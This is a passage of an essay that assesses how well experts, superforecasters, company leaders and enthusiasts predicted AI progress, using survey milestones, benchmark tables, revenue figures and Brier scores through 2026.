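In 2016, the researchers gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached by the end of 2026. If they were well calibrated, at least 14 of the 28 should have been reached by then. By Alexander's grading, 11 already had been by 2023. Fluent translation, telephone banking and a recorded voice that passes for human are obvious candidates for the other three, though someone would have to judge whether each meets its definition. The forecasts for these easier milestones were therefore not obviously too early or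 too late.

Such grades depend on judgement. Alexander's table for 2016 counts as achieved two milestones that the table for 2022 leaves open: transcribing speech as well as a person can, and reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from video.

Another, less flattering explanation for the good results is that many respondents probably used "ten years" to mean that a task was hard but not extremely hard. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median date was 2026, exactly ten years after the survey. These tasks include outrunning the best people over five kilometres, writing a song that listeners can't tell from Taylor Swift's, and working out the physics of a virtual world. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all 15 were equally far off.

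Alexander compares this to Platt's law, a joke that AI is always about 30 years away. If respondents choose a number of years that feels right, their predicted dates should move later as time passes. If they have real information about when something will happen, the dates should change only when there is news. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date moved three years later, halfway between the six years expected under the first pattern and the zero expected under the second. Someone who always predicted that AI would be able to write history essays in seven years would have been exactly right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022.

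Alexander's count makes the 2022 survey look less accurate than it was. Nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came on time or late. But the earliest date in the survey was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so none could be late yet. Three of the nine had also happened before the survey began. Researchers gave 2027 for winning at poker, although a program had beaten champions in 2019. Some may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened.

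The milestones that ChatGPT met are better evidence. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which the researchers expected milestones to be met was also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys more often ask for forecasts of benchmark scores, which are easier to grade. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a September 2025 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

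The institute's monthly panel soon made a similar mistake. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast was still much too slow, but the five years of progress they expected amounted to only a handful of problems.

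A different group did well on benchmarks. Epoch AI graded forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly followers of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress:

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
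| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. Judging by the AI Futures Project's leaderboard figures, about two thirds of the participants answered after the announcement. A rise from 24% to 40% in a year is much easier to foresee than one that starts at 2%.

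Survey participants underestimated the three companies' revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an old figure to start from. Revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected too little growth. They thought revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, and it grew almost fivefold.

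These people also expected unusually fast progress, and half of them predicted high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Enthusiasts will score well in a year of rapid progress even if they don't understand AI, so it takes a slow year to tell understanding from enthusiasm. This group overestimated public concern, which is a hint that they were just enthusiastic, since people who think about AI all day may assume that others do too.

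Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that most had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Todd's own forecasts, some of them made as a member of the monthly panel, were also too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

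Todd attributes part of this to adding gains instead of multiplying them. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, a later step of the same size may take it from 10% to 20%, but it is natural to expect 12%. Todd was also unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, so chose a forecast between the faster trend and the older one.

Some of the panel's misses were small. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the software tasks that models could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take people. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Anthropic's Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly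 expected little visible effect on employment or the size of the economy.

Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison, with forecasts that were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked well. The results in AI Forecast Ledger look much worse. By August 2026 it had judged five prominent public predictions and found that only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

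The Ledger and Todd can both be right. The Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss. Todd's comparison is more useful for judging roughly when to expect something. But five settled predictions are too few to show much, and Todd alone judged which statements by company leaders count.

A forecast can also overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described very rapid progress. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the real pace was about 65% of the scenario's, and Todd puts it at 70–90%. But the scenario put the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

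### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November, it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed.

Almost nobody expected this so soon. The median estimate from more than 1,000 AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

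In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts for the chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If the institute's five mathematicians decide that AI's contribution was large enough, a forecast of 81% will get a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.04, and a forecast of 30% will get 0.49.

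The difference in scores is large, but an expert who said 81% didn't necessarily see 2026 coming. Spread evenly over the fifteen years from 2026 to 2040, 81% comes to

81% ÷ 15 ≈ 5% a year

The forecasters gave about the same chance for 2026 alone. An expert can get an excellent score for a forecast about 2040 and still have been as surprised by the date as everyone else. A single outcome also cannot refute a forecast of 30%.

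A forecaster's record can look good or bad depending on when somebody checks it. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast scores 0.36, where lower is better. An imaginary sceptic who gave only 5% would score 0.0025. But if both had given the same numbers for 2026, a solution that year would bring McLau's average to 0.26 and the sceptic's to 0.45, so one breakthrough can reverse the ranking when there are only two years to compare.

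### How far a track record reaches

In Epoch AI's results, participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well on their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The 2025 scores therefore didn't help to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe.

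People who disagree about the next twenty years of AI can agree about the next one. Epoch AI explains that a person can expect high benchmark scores soon and still expect a long wait for machines that do everything, if they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes work hard. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with clear instructions and quick feedback. A researcher who correctly predicts next year's FrontierMath score has shown some understanding of how fast models improve at such problems, but that understanding is little help in predicting when a machine will know how to handle a crying toddler. It also doesn't help in predicting which meaning of common sense a judge will choose.

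AI may be unusually hard to forecast. In 2023 Alexander cited a comparison of Metaculus forecasts with a simple formula based on how often things have happened before. The forecasters beat the formula by 1.25 points on questions of all kinds, but by only 0.88 on 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder. By November 2026, AI systems could match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander reports that both the systems and the people had kept underestimating AI. Some specialists deny that this is a special problem.

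They could have a point, because these misses are less independent than they look. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 50% chance by 2026, and all ten happen. If the milestones have nothing to do with each other, the chance of that is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

and the forecaster was almost certainly too pessimistic. But if all ten depend on the same invention, the chance is 50%, and the result is no more surprising than one coin landing heads. Real milestones lie somewhere in between. ChatGPT met five of AI Impacts' milestones at once, so the researchers' five errors about them are closer to one error, which was not expecting a program like ChatGPT.

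The same is true of the risk levels in Epoch AI's report. Participants gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk in 2025, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. This is very weak evidence of poor forecasting, because there were only three events and a single more capable model could have raised all three ratings.

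Most of the forecasts since early 2025 that underestimated the pace of progress concern the same few companies, whose models improved for largely the same reasons. Forecasters therefore got dozens of questions right or wrong depending on whether they expected the acceleration. If progress slows in 2027, their records could reverse just as quickly.

Surveys of distant events give even fewer chances to check forecasts. Michie's 67 computer scientists all forecast the same event, and Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions more or less concern that event too. Their errors were also in the opposite direction from the recent ones, so someone who responded to the failures of the 1960s by moving every date later would have been even more wrong about mathematics in 2026.
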